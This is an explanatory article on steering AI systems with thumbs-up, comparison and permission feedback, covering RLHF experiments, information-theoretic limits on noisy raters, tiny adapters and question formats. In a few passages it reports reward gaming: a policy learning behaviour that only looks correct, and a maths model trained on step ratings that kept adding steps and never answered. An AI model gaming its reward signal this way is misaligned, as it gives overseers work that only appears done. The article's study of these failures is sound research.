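# Steering AI systems with simple human judgements: designing feedback for non-experts

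## What one-bit feedback is and how an AI system learns from it

One-bit feedback is a way of steering an AI system with simple two-way answers, such as a thumbs up or down, a choice between two outputs, or a yes or no to an action the system proposes. Strictly, a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. One such answer provides very little information, but software can collect hundreds or thousands and fit a model to them. This approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped shape the language models behind today's chat assistants. Designers like it because people can answer such questions without training in machine learning, and often without being able to do the task themselves.

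*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard example, in which a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a high numerical score, called the reward, and normally somebody has to write a formula for that score. In this case, a person instead looked at pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The robot learned the movement from about 900 picks, made in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot meanwhile practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, because the simulation ran much faster than real time. For comparison, the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced what they considered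 a much less elegant flip.

### The loop

Two parts of the system learn. The policy chooses what the robot does at each instant. The reward model assigns a number to each instant of behaviour, as a prediction of how well the person would like it. Training then goes round like this:

1. The policy runs in the simulator, and software records the result. At first the robot flails at random.
2. The software cuts short clips from the recordings and presents two of them.
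3. The person picks the better clip, or presses "tie" or "can't tell".
4. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers fit the picks collected so far.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards behaviour that scores highly under the reward model. The robot now moves differently, and its new movements supply new clips.

These steps run in parallel, so the robot never has to wait for an answer. The person judges less than 1% of what the robot does, and the reward model scores all of it.

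The fresh clips are essential. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

### From a pick to a number

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links rewards to choices. The one used here is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the reward model's numbers over every instant of clip A and call the sum rA; do the same for clip B. Then

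P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose rA − rB = 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both sums doesn't change it. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. If the person picks A in the example, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks B, which the model had rated at 27%, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a correction about 2.7 times as strong. Because rA is a sum over the whole clip, one pick adjusts the numbers for all the instants in it (15 to 60 in the robotics tasks). From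 many overlapping picks, the model gradually learns which instants deserved the credit.

People also sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%, however large the gap. Without this assumption, a mistake on an obvious pair would have a predicted probability near zero.

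### What the 2017 experiments found

The backflip was the showpiece, but most of the evidence came from tasks that already had a reward formula. The researchers hid the formula from the agent and used it only to measure the result.

| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Contractors; an author for two tasks | Close to training on the true reward |
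| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning on most; failure on Qbert |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | Authors | Consistent flips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah robot on one leg | 800 | Authors | Moves forward on one leg |
| Enduro, keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | Authors | Level for much of the time; changes of background confuse it |

The contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, or half an hour to five hours per task. The researchers also ran the loop with a simulated judge that always answered according to the true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human judges, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to understand.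 In the racing game Enduro, human judges helped more than the game's own score, because an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes and the judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

Each human result in these benchmarks comes from a single run, while the machine baselines are averages of three or five runs, so small differences mean little. The networks were also tiny by present standards. The robotics reward model, for example, had two layers of 64 units. The paper's authors judged the backflip themselves, though people usually cite it as proof that anyone can teach a machine. The benchmark tasks are better evidence about non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning who get at most brief instructions.

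The team also used simulated answers to test some of its design choices. It had normally chosen the pairs on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Learning from comparisons clearly beat learning from numerical scores on the robotics tasks, where the scale of the rewards varies widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

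### Verdicts, comparisons and permissions

Picking one of two clips is a pairwise comparison. A person can also give one bit of feedback by judging a single output as good or bad (a verdict) or by allowing or blocking a proposed action (a permission).

A verdict needs only one output on the screen, which makes it easy to fit into a product. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a verdict gives the person nothing to measure the output against, so they have to keep their standard steady themselves. A comparison lets the person measure each output against the other, but it yields a winner even when both are bad, and the answer alone does not show that they were.

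Permission differs in that the person answers before anything has happened, and the answer has an effect whether or not the system ever learns from it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used permission both to block harmful moves and to provide training data. A person watched every frame of three slowed-down Atari games for 4.5 hours and blocked any move that would cause a predefined catastrophe, such as the Pong paddle drifting too near the bottom of the screen. Every move, labelled blocked or allowed, was then used to train a classifier that took over the blocking at full speed. Pong and Space Invaders ended with no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the character could die in more varied ways, deaths only fell, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. The overseers were two of the paper's authors, and they had chosen catastrophes that a last-moment move could avert,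 so the job took vigilance but no skill at the game.

A designer can't assume that every click on "approve" records a judgement, because vigilance is hard to sustain. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Both questions take a yes or a no, but an answer that is nearly always yes carries far less than one bit of information. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one routine prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automatic check was replacing the prompts by default. The testers also had no files of their own at stake, so people guarding real work may well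 do better.

### Who answers, and whether they mean to

All of this feedback is explicit, meaning that somebody asks for it and the person answers in order to inform the system. Implicit feedback is a signal read from what people do anyway, such as accepting a suggestion. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed people watching an agent perform a task badly, trained a network to infer from their facial reactions which events were better or worse, and then improved the agent with live reactions. The watcher does no extra work, but the designer has to establish what a grimace means before it can train anything. Kaufmann and colleagues class even an emergency stop as implicit, because whoever hits the button wants the robot to stop and isn't trying to teach it.

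Newcomers may also lack experience with the interface or knowledge of the subject. A nurse rating medical answers for the first time knows the subject but has to learn the interface, while a practised rater may never have studied medicine. Brief instructions can teach the interface in minutes. Missing subject knowledge is harder to fix, and a simple button does nothing to reduce the problem. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging, because short clips mean little to someone who has never played. That was enough for most of these games. OpenAI acknowledged that, in general, the system can do no better than the judge's sense of what looks correct, and that a policy may learn behaviour that only looks correct.

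### From button presses to language models

People were training machines with a button well before 2017. In the early 2000s, researchers borrowed clicker training from animal trainers to teach tricks to robotic and simulated dogs. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) then presented a more general framework called TAMER and tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, a person watched a program play Tetris and pressed "p" after a good placement or "n" after a bad one. The instructions let trainers press several times for emphasis or not at all, so the feedback could carry slightly more than one bit.

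The program fitted a model of the trainer's responses and always chose the placement with the highest predicted approval. When the trainer gave no feedback, the program left the model unchanged, because the trainer might have looked away. In the other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the program chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds. No one can press a key that fast, so the program spread the credit for each press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

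Nine people trained Tetris programs, which cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, while the published methods used for comparison cleared five at most. Some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so learning from people was faster but led to weaker play in the end. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen with one, which is encouraging, though four is a small group.

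TAMER treats each press as a judgement that already accounts for long-term consequences, so the program only has to look for the next action the trainer would approve of. The trainer also has to watch while the agent acts, which Christiano and colleagues pointed out is unnecessary when people compare recorded clips. Two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. Language models are trained with the same loop, but people judge written replies instead of clips. Kaufmann and colleagues credit RLHF with a decisive role in directing these models' capabilities towards human objectives. Comparisons are now so dominant that many people use "RLHF" to mean only learning from preferences, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

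### What the designer controls

A feedback channel consists of what a person sees, the answers they can give, and how an answer changes the system. The button they press is probably the least important part, though it is the most visible.

People can judge only what they can see in a clip. The standard versions of the 2017 robotics tasks penalise large torques in the robot's joints, but torque isn't visible in a video, so the researchers dropped the penalty. Someone building a real robot doesn't have that option. If high torque burns out the motors, comparing clips won't teach the policy to avoid it, however many comparisons people make. Designers also have to choose how long the clips should be. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and very short ones wasted time because the judges first had to work out what was going on.

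Each permitted answer also needs a defined effect. In the 2017 loop, "tie" counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded "can't tell" answers. Merging the two into one "skip" button would have treated equally good clips the same as clips the person couldn't compare.

The timing of questions matters for both the learner and the person answering. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robotics comparisons from the robot's first random movements, then asked for the rest at a falling rate as training went on. Their contractors worked in uneven bursts, which may have concentrated the answers on a narrow range of behaviour. Metz and colleagues also consider the person's condition, including how much they know and how tired they are when asked.

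The same yes-or-no answers can lead to different outcomes depending on how the system uses them. In a second version of their experiment, Saunders and colleagues again had a person identify catastrophic moves, but after the initial period of human oversight, the agent only lost points for making those moves instead of being blocked from making them. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting the penalty for entering the forbidden zone and had to move the paddle back into it to relearn it.

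## Estimating how many judgements a task needs

Calculating the smallest number of answers that could be enough takes a few minutes and rules out some plans before anyone designs a button.

### How much one answer can carry

An answer is informative to the extent that nobody could have predicted it. If an answer had probability p beforehand, it carries −log2(p) bits, which comes to exactly one bit when p is one half. The average over both possible answers is the entropy of the question:

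H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Users approve Claude Code permission prompts 97% of the time. Each "no" carries about 5 bits of information because it is rare, while each "yes" carries 0.04. The average is 0.19 bits per click, so a hundred clicks hold about as much information as 19 answers to an evenly split question. Users reject Claude's plans 39% of the time, which gives an average of 0.96 bits. A 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits and a 99/1 split gives 0.08.

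These figures are for a system that has only the overall rate to predict from. If it can already predict which plans a user will reject, the answers provide less information. Either way, prompts that users nearly always approve are unlikely to provide much training data.

### What mistakes cost

People also answer wrongly. Rater noise is the share of judgements that differ from what the same person would say with care and full information. If a share e of the answers is wrong at random, each answer carries at most

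1 − H(e) bits.

A yes/no answer has at most one bit of entropy. If the person errs with probability e, H(e) of that reflects only whether they erred, so the answer gives at most 1 − H(e) bits of information about the question.

| Error rate | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed to pick one of 1,000 behaviours, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
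| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | About 340 |

The first few mistakes lose the most information. An error rate of 10% destroys nearly half of it, because there is no way to tell which answers are wrong. Someone who was always wrong would be as useful as someone who was always right, since the software could flip their answers. The 5% row matches the assumption in the 2017 backflip work that one answer in ten is a random guess, since half of those guesses would be right.

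A judgement provides less information when one answer is much more likely to be right than the other, and mistakes reduce it further. If the right answer is "yes" 97% of the time and people err 10% of the time, each answer provides about 0.07 bits, and most of the "no" answers are mistakes.

A designer can estimate the error rate, e, by asking people some questions twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answers. If errors are independent, the two answers will differ at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so 18% disagreement implies a 10% error rate. This measures only random error. Someone who misreads a certain kind of output the same way every time will give the same answer twice, and neither repetition nor the formula above corrects for that.

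### One behaviour in a thousand

The right-hand column of the table comes from an example. Suppose a writing assistant has three settings (length, formality and amount of detail) with ten levels each, and one of the 1,000 combinations suits the user. Finding it takes about 10 bits, since log2(1,000) is 9.97. If every answer is correct, ten questions are enough. The first narrows 1,000 combinations to 500, the second to 250, and so on. If 10% of answers are wrong, the minimum rises to about 19 answers, and if 25% are wrong, to about 53.

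The number of judgements needed grows slowly with the number of possible combinations. A fourth setting with ten levels would make 10,000 combinations but add only 3.3 bits. Prior knowledge reduces the number needed. If half of all users want the factory default and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999 combinations, the average falls to 6 bits.

All of these are lower bounds, and they rest on the strong assumption that the questions are ideal. Suppose the assistant shows one combination at a time and asks "Is this exactly what you want?" The first answer is almost certainly "no" and carries about 0.01 bits, and the search takes around 500 perfect answers on average. At the other extreme, nobody can answer "Is your favourite among these 500 combinations?" The assistant has to ask about something a person can look at, such as two sample replies, and these will rarely split the possibilities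 cleanly.

Noise widens the gap between the bound and the number of answers needed in practice. A simple remedy is to ask each of the ten halving questions several times and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, asking each question five times (50 answers) finds the right combination 92% of the time, while the bound is 19 answers. If 25% are wrong, each question must be asked 19 times (190 answers) to reach 91%. Methods that use all the earlier answers to choose each question by its expected information gain can come closer to the bound.

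The formula is perhaps most useful in reverse, to find how many behaviours a fixed number of answers can distinguish. Thirty answers at 20% error provide at most 8.3 bits, enough to choose among about 320 behaviours if the questions are ideal. If each user answers only three questions, a product gets at most 0.8 bits per user, which can't reliably settle a choice between two presets. Such a product has to pool answers across users or give up on personal settings.

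### Bits per minute

A question with more possible answers has a higher ceiling. With k equally likely answers the ceiling is log2(k), so picking the best of three options gives up to 1.58 bits. Ranking four items gives up to 4.58, because there are 24 possible orders. (A ranking of four settles six pairwise comparisons, but they overlap: if A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to ask about A and C.)

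Yet the limit is usually people's time, most of which they spend reading. The table below assumes that a person takes a minute to read each reply, then 5 seconds to press a button, 10 seconds to choose a star rating or 30 seconds to put four replies in order. These times are invented for illustration, and a designer should replace them with measured ones.

| Format | Ceiling per answer (bits) | Time per answer | Ceiling per minute (bits) |
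|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down on one reply | 1 | 65 s | 0.92 |
| Better of two replies | 1 | 125 s | 0.48 |
| Best of three replies | 1.58 | 185 s | 0.51 |
| Five-star rating of one reply | 2.32 | 70 s | 1.99 |
| Full ranking of four replies | 4.58 | 270 s | 1.02 |

A pairwise comparison comes out worst, since the person reads two replies to give one bit. But the table leaves out mistakes. If people err on 20% of verdicts and 10% of comparisons, the two formats nearly tie, at about 0.26 and 0.25 bits a minute. The star rating can lose an even larger share of its maximum information. If someone gives the rating they would give on reflection only 60% of the time, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other four, the 2.32 bits drop to 0.55. That is 0.47 bits a minute, still ahead of the other two but by much less than the table suggests. So the choice of format depends on error rates,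 which differ by format and can't be calculated from a formula.

People can judge short outputs much faster than long ones. The contractors who judged robot clips in 2017 took three to five seconds per pair, which allows 12 to 20 bits a minute. But if each reply takes a minute to read, the 53 comparisons needed at 25% error would take almost two hours.

### Why so few bits can change a large model

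Fifty answers can be enough to steer a model with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because they only have to pick out a behaviour from what the model can already do. A language model trained on much of the internet can write curtly or at length, so a user who wants curt replies needs to convey only which of the two to use.

The best evidence on this comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models, each made up of an original and a version trained with reinforcement learning. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in the original model's solutions, they checked which token the trained model would have chosen. The two models disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and these clustered where the original had been least certain how to go on. In almost every disagreement, the trained model's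 choice was among the original's top five, and on average it was about the second most likely.

The researchers then replaced the original model's choice with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This was inevitable, because the procedure reproduces the trained model's text, so two variations are more informative. Random swaps didn't help, but swapping only where the original model was uncertain recovered all of the gain in one pair of models and some or most of it in the others.

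In another experiment, Akgül and colleagues had a small model attempt 150 problems 20 times each, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. They kept 50 problems with mixed results and trained the model on those 1,000 attempts, mostly adjusting it where it was uncertain. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 29.8% to 50.2%. A version that other researchers had trained on about 8,000 problems with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 49.6%. The 3,000 marks hold at most 3,000 bits of information, and tuning the method used a little more. Training on the correct attempts alone raised the score to only 39.8%, so about half of the gain depended on the wrong attempts, which collecting only thumbs up would miss.

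Selection works only if the model sometimes produces the behaviour a person wants. If it never does, every answer is "no", the entropy of the answers is zero, and the feedback provides no information about how to produce that behaviour.

### Counting bits in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) connects the number of bits in the feedback to the size of the change a model needs. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix of weights in the model, and the thickness of the thin matrices is called its rank. At rank 1, the thinnest setting, an adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters.

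The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. It goes like this:

1. The model makes one complete attempt at a problem, called an episode, and a checker scores it.
2. Training adjusts the weights to make that attempt more or less likely. The update is G = S × A, where S is the direction that makes the attempt more likely and A (the advantage) measures how far the score lies above or below the average for that problem.
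3. The direction S depends only on the model and its own attempt, so it holds no new information about what the checker rewards. Only A does.
4. Processing can't create information. The update therefore tells the model at most H(A) bits about the reward, and if A has b distinguishable levels, that is at most log2(b).

A right-or-wrong score gives about one bit of information per episode, regardless of the model's size or the attempt's length. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has almost ten times that many parameters, so it should be able to store all the information the training provides.

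The experiments supported this. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of the runs. The team avoided Qwen models for this test because Qwen's developers had already trained them on data meant to improve their maths. A larger run on harder problems did use a Qwen model, and its learning curves were nearly identical for adapters of different sizes and for full training. By contrast, when the team trained models to imitate written-out examples, where every token carries information, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

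The figure of 320,000 bits is an upper limit. If the model had solved nine in ten of the problems, the same checks could have provided at most about 150,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab also points out that reinforcement learning isn't inherently limited to one bit per episode, since a method that learned to predict its surroundings could take in more.

These scores came from a program that compared the model's answer with a known correct one. The experiments therefore limit what a bit of feedback can achieve, but they did not test human raters. A person who errs 20% of the time would have to give about 1.15 million evenly split answers to convey 320,000 bits, which is 1,600 hours of work at five seconds each. A reward model doesn't remove this constraint, because although it may score millions of outputs, everything it learned from people about their wishes came from their answers. A designer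 should therefore count human judgements rather than training episodes.

### How small the change can get

Some models need fewer than three million trained parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyLoRA, a method for training very small adapters. TinyLoRA prepares a few fixed random changes to each weight matrix and learns only how much of each to mix in, using the same mixing numbers throughout the model. With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

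The paper gives the untrained model two different scores on GSM8K, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table of results, so it is unclear how much training improved the score. The gain is 15 points from the first figure and under 4 from the second. The average over six maths tests, most of them harder, is better evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% in published results for training all 7.6 billion parameters.

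Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions gave 83% on GSM8K, against 91% with right-or-wrong scores. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains far more information, but most of it concerns wording and layout. Nothing marks the parts that matter, so the model has to learn them all. Scoring k attempts at a problem gives at most k bits of useful information, but all of it concerns success. The researchers guess that 13 parameters can be enough because the model already had the knowledge and training changed only its style, perhaps by getting it to write longer solutions.

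The 26 bytes are the size of the finished change, not the amount of feedback needed to find it. Training went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, for a total of 90,000 automatic checks. Most of the information in those checks was redundant or went into averaging out random variation.

A more efficient search can reduce that number. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used a program that tries a setting for the handful of parameters, scores it on a batch of problems and uses all the scores so far to choose the next setting. Averaged over four models and adapters of up to four parameters, it passed the final accuracy of standard reinforcement learning after about 2,000 checked solutions, compared with 101,000 for the standard method. However, the standard method had gained only about one percentage point, and the new method trained for the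 exact way of generating answers that the test used.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested independently whether tiny adapters work in general, with mixed results. A four-parameter adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard maths test by 7 to 10 points. Under standard training, adapters with up to four parameters changed the scores of similarly sized Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues had also found that Llama needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training. A few bits can select a behaviour only if earlier training has already brought the model close to it.

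There is less evidence outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that very small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary ones across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a larger adapter, then trained the tiny one to imitate it token by token. The finished change was therefore small in these fields too, but the tiny adapter needed much richer feedback than one bit per attempt to learn it. For human preferences, the nearest result is an experiment described in the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), where adapter-based RLHF on LLaMA-7B matched or slightly beat full training. That result concerns the size of the adapter and doesn't show how many ratings people had to give.

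### The dispute over bit-counting

The same arithmetic can make this kind of training look extremely inefficient, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text, and each token can teach it up to about 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single right-or-wrong judgement, which provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, it learns less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that, for the same amount of computing, reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining. A judgement provides a full bit only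 when the model succeeds half the time, and a model that nearly always succeeds or fails learns little from each result.

Ord and Thinking Machines Lab don't contradict each other, because Ord considers how much computing each bit of information requires, while Thinking Machines Lab considers how much space the bits take up. But if reinforcement learning provides so little information, we need to explain why it succeeds.

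One explanation is that the bits carry different kinds of information. Pretraining provides a great many bits, but most concern details such as which synonym came next, and these are close to noise for any particular task. A right-or-wrong score provides one bit that is entirely about the task. A small number of these bits can be enough if the model is already close to doing the task well, but they are far too few for a model that is far from it, such as one that had never learned English. Ord acknowledges much of this, noting that his figures are upper limits and that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use to anyone.

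*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a student project at Stanford, reports a small experiment relevant to both arguments. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with three kinds of feedback. The sparsest was one right-or-wrong score per attempt. The second came from a model that rated each step of the reasoning, and the third compared every token with what a stronger model would have written. A rank-1 adapter did as well as full training in all three cases, whereas the denser feedback should have needed larger adapters if more bits require more capacity.

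Right-or-wrong scores carried the fewest bits of feedback and gave the best results. They raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%, where it settled after only 1,600 attempts. Token-by-token feedback raised it to about 43%. Step ratings raised it to around 48%, but it then fell to zero because the model learned to keep adding steps and never gave an answer. With 100 test problems and short training runs, the study could easily have missed modest differences between adapter sizes. The collapse is harder to attribute to chance because it happened with every adapter size and with full training.

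So the number of bits offered doesn't predict how large a change the model needs, or how much it will improve. It still sets a lower bound, because no method can get more information out of people's answers than they contain. A plan that falls below this minimum will fail however good the training is. Above the minimum, the designer needs to run a pilot by collecting a few hundred judgements, training on half of them and then on all of them, and checking whether the second half still improved the model.

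Ord's concern also changes when people give the feedback, because their time is usually scarcer than computing power. Long tasks are still a problem, since someone has to read a long result to give one bit of information. Ord also guesses that reinforcement learning will produce great depth in the areas it trains on and little improvement elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had aimed at. If that also holds for human judgements, a team that has collected enough of them to fix the tone of an assistant's medical replies can't assume that its legal replies have improved, and should plan to collect separate judgements for those.

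## Choosing the form of the question

A person can judge outputs with a thumbs up or down, a number, a choice between two, a ranking of several, or a ranking that also shows how far apart the outputs are. Several teams have tested how well people answer in these forms, mostly with short robot clips, and their results don't all agree.

### A model of imperfect answers

One formula covers all these forms. Let r(c) be how good the answer c is by the person's own lights. The probability that they give it rises with exp(β × r(c)):

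P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over every answer c′ the person could have given. The number β (beta) describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they answer at random, and when β is large they almost always give the best answer. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry rule from the backflip experiment. If one option is better by 1, a person picks it 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3.

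*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every form of feedback, even though some questions are much harder to answer than others.

### Five ways to ask

Take someone who is judging summaries of a news article. To give a verdict, they need a standard in mind for what counts as good enough. If t is that standard, the formula becomes

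P(thumb up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r − t)))

The answer shows only whether the summary fell above or below the person's standard, and standards drift. With β = 1, a summary half a point above the standard gets a thumbs up 62% of the time. If the person then reads some excellent summaries and their standard rises by one point, the same summary gets a thumbs up only 38% of the time. The system can't determine from the answers alone whether the person has become stricter or the summary is worse.

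A numeric rating shows roughly how good the summary is, but the rater needs a separate standard for each boundary between neighbouring scores. Any of these standards can drift, and one person's 6 may be another's 8. The steps may also be uneven. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scale on which going from 5 to 7 feels different from going from 3 to 5.

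In a pairwise comparison, the person has to remember two summaries but doesn't need to decide how good a summary should be, because any standard would apply equally to both. The answer shows which summary they prefer, but not by how much or whether either is good. Comparisons can also be circular. Someone might prefer A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it reads better. No set of scores fits all three answers. The best a reward model can do is score the summaries equally, so the three judgements don't help it rank them, however carefully they were made. If the person has to choose every time, they will guess when they have no preference, and the software will record the guess as a preference.

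In one variant, scale feedback, the person rates how strongly they prefer one output to the other, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), earlier work found that a system learned more from these ratings than from plain choices. The ratings still don't show whether both outputs are bad.

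To rank several summaries, a person has to keep them all in mind and usually reread some. A single ranking can't contain circular answers, though the person's reasons may still change from one list to the next. If two lists have no summaries in common, the worst in one could be better than the best in the other. Including one summary in both lists links them.

Ranking with distances records the order of the outputs, the rough size of the gaps between them and their overall level. In the version that Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, people dragged outputs into slots on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent". They could leave slots empty or put two outputs in the same one. But people have to keep the scale steady while they compare the outputs, so drifting standards are a problem again.

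### "Both equal" and "can't tell"

A comparison needs separate buttons for "both equal" and "can't tell", because the two answers should affect the reward model differently.

When a tie counts as half a vote for each clip, as in the backflip experiment, the training penalty is the average of the penalties for the two possible picks. If the reward model scores the clips 1 point apart, the penalty is 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal. A tie is therefore informative because it pulls the two scores together, whereas "can't tell" gives no reason to move either score.

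Suppose someone without medical training compares two replies about a drug dose, one of which is dangerous. If "equal" is the only way to skip the question, choosing it will train the reward model to score both replies the same.

People can also tick "I don't know" when they mean that two items are equal. This probably happened in the text task run by Ou and colleagues, where people who had to rank summaries without ties ticked "I don't know" much more often than people who could rank them as equal. The midpoint of a slider is ambiguous in a similar way, since it can mean "average" or "no idea".

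The two answers also call for different responses from the designer. Many ties suggest that the outputs no longer differ in ways people care about, while many "can't tell" answers suggest that people need more context or that someone else should answer. Ou and colleagues recommend collecting both, but their software discarded both before learning from the remaining answers, so their study doesn't show how much either would have helped.

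### How fine to make a scale

Yu and colleagues tested whether non-experts can use a ten-point scale reliably. They recruited 90 crowdworkers to watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers judged each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't tell the workers that the last 100 clips were exact copies of the first 100.

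| Measure | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to the same clip | 76.3% | 25.2% |
| Within one point | – | 58.2% |
| Within two points | – | 77.7% |
| Workers whose answers changed significantly between halves | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Average time for the whole study | 29 min 22 s | 29 min 56 s |

Even when a difference of two points counts as agreement, two random scores from 0 to 10 agree only about 40% of the time, while two random verdicts agree half the time. If small differences don't matter, the scores were therefore about as steady as the verdicts. They also took almost no extra time.

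Scores varied more between people than verdicts did. A typical scorer's answers followed a significantly different pattern from those of 84% of the other scorers, compared with 58% for verdicts. Averaging raw scores from many people therefore mixes different scales.

To correct for this, Yu and colleagues developed a rescaling method called STEADY, which treats one person's scores as two overlapping groups, preferred and not preferred:

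1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average to form the two groups.
2. It puts each new score in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest preferred score and the highest non-preferred score across, which reduces the overlap.
4. It weights each score by its position. A score on the far side of its group, away from the other group, counts for more than one near the boundary.

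If someone never scores below 6 and averages 8, STEADY would probably treat a 7 from this person as negative, even though 7 is well above the midpoint of the scale.

The researchers then used the TAMER framework to train a separate robot controller on each worker's answers. On a measure that ran from −50 to 14, controllers trained on rescaled scores earned an average of 4.2 points more than those trained on verdicts and 5.1 points more than those trained on raw scores, so the finer scale helped only after rescaling. STEADY may help less elsewhere, because the researchers developed and tested it on the same set of answers and the task was simple.

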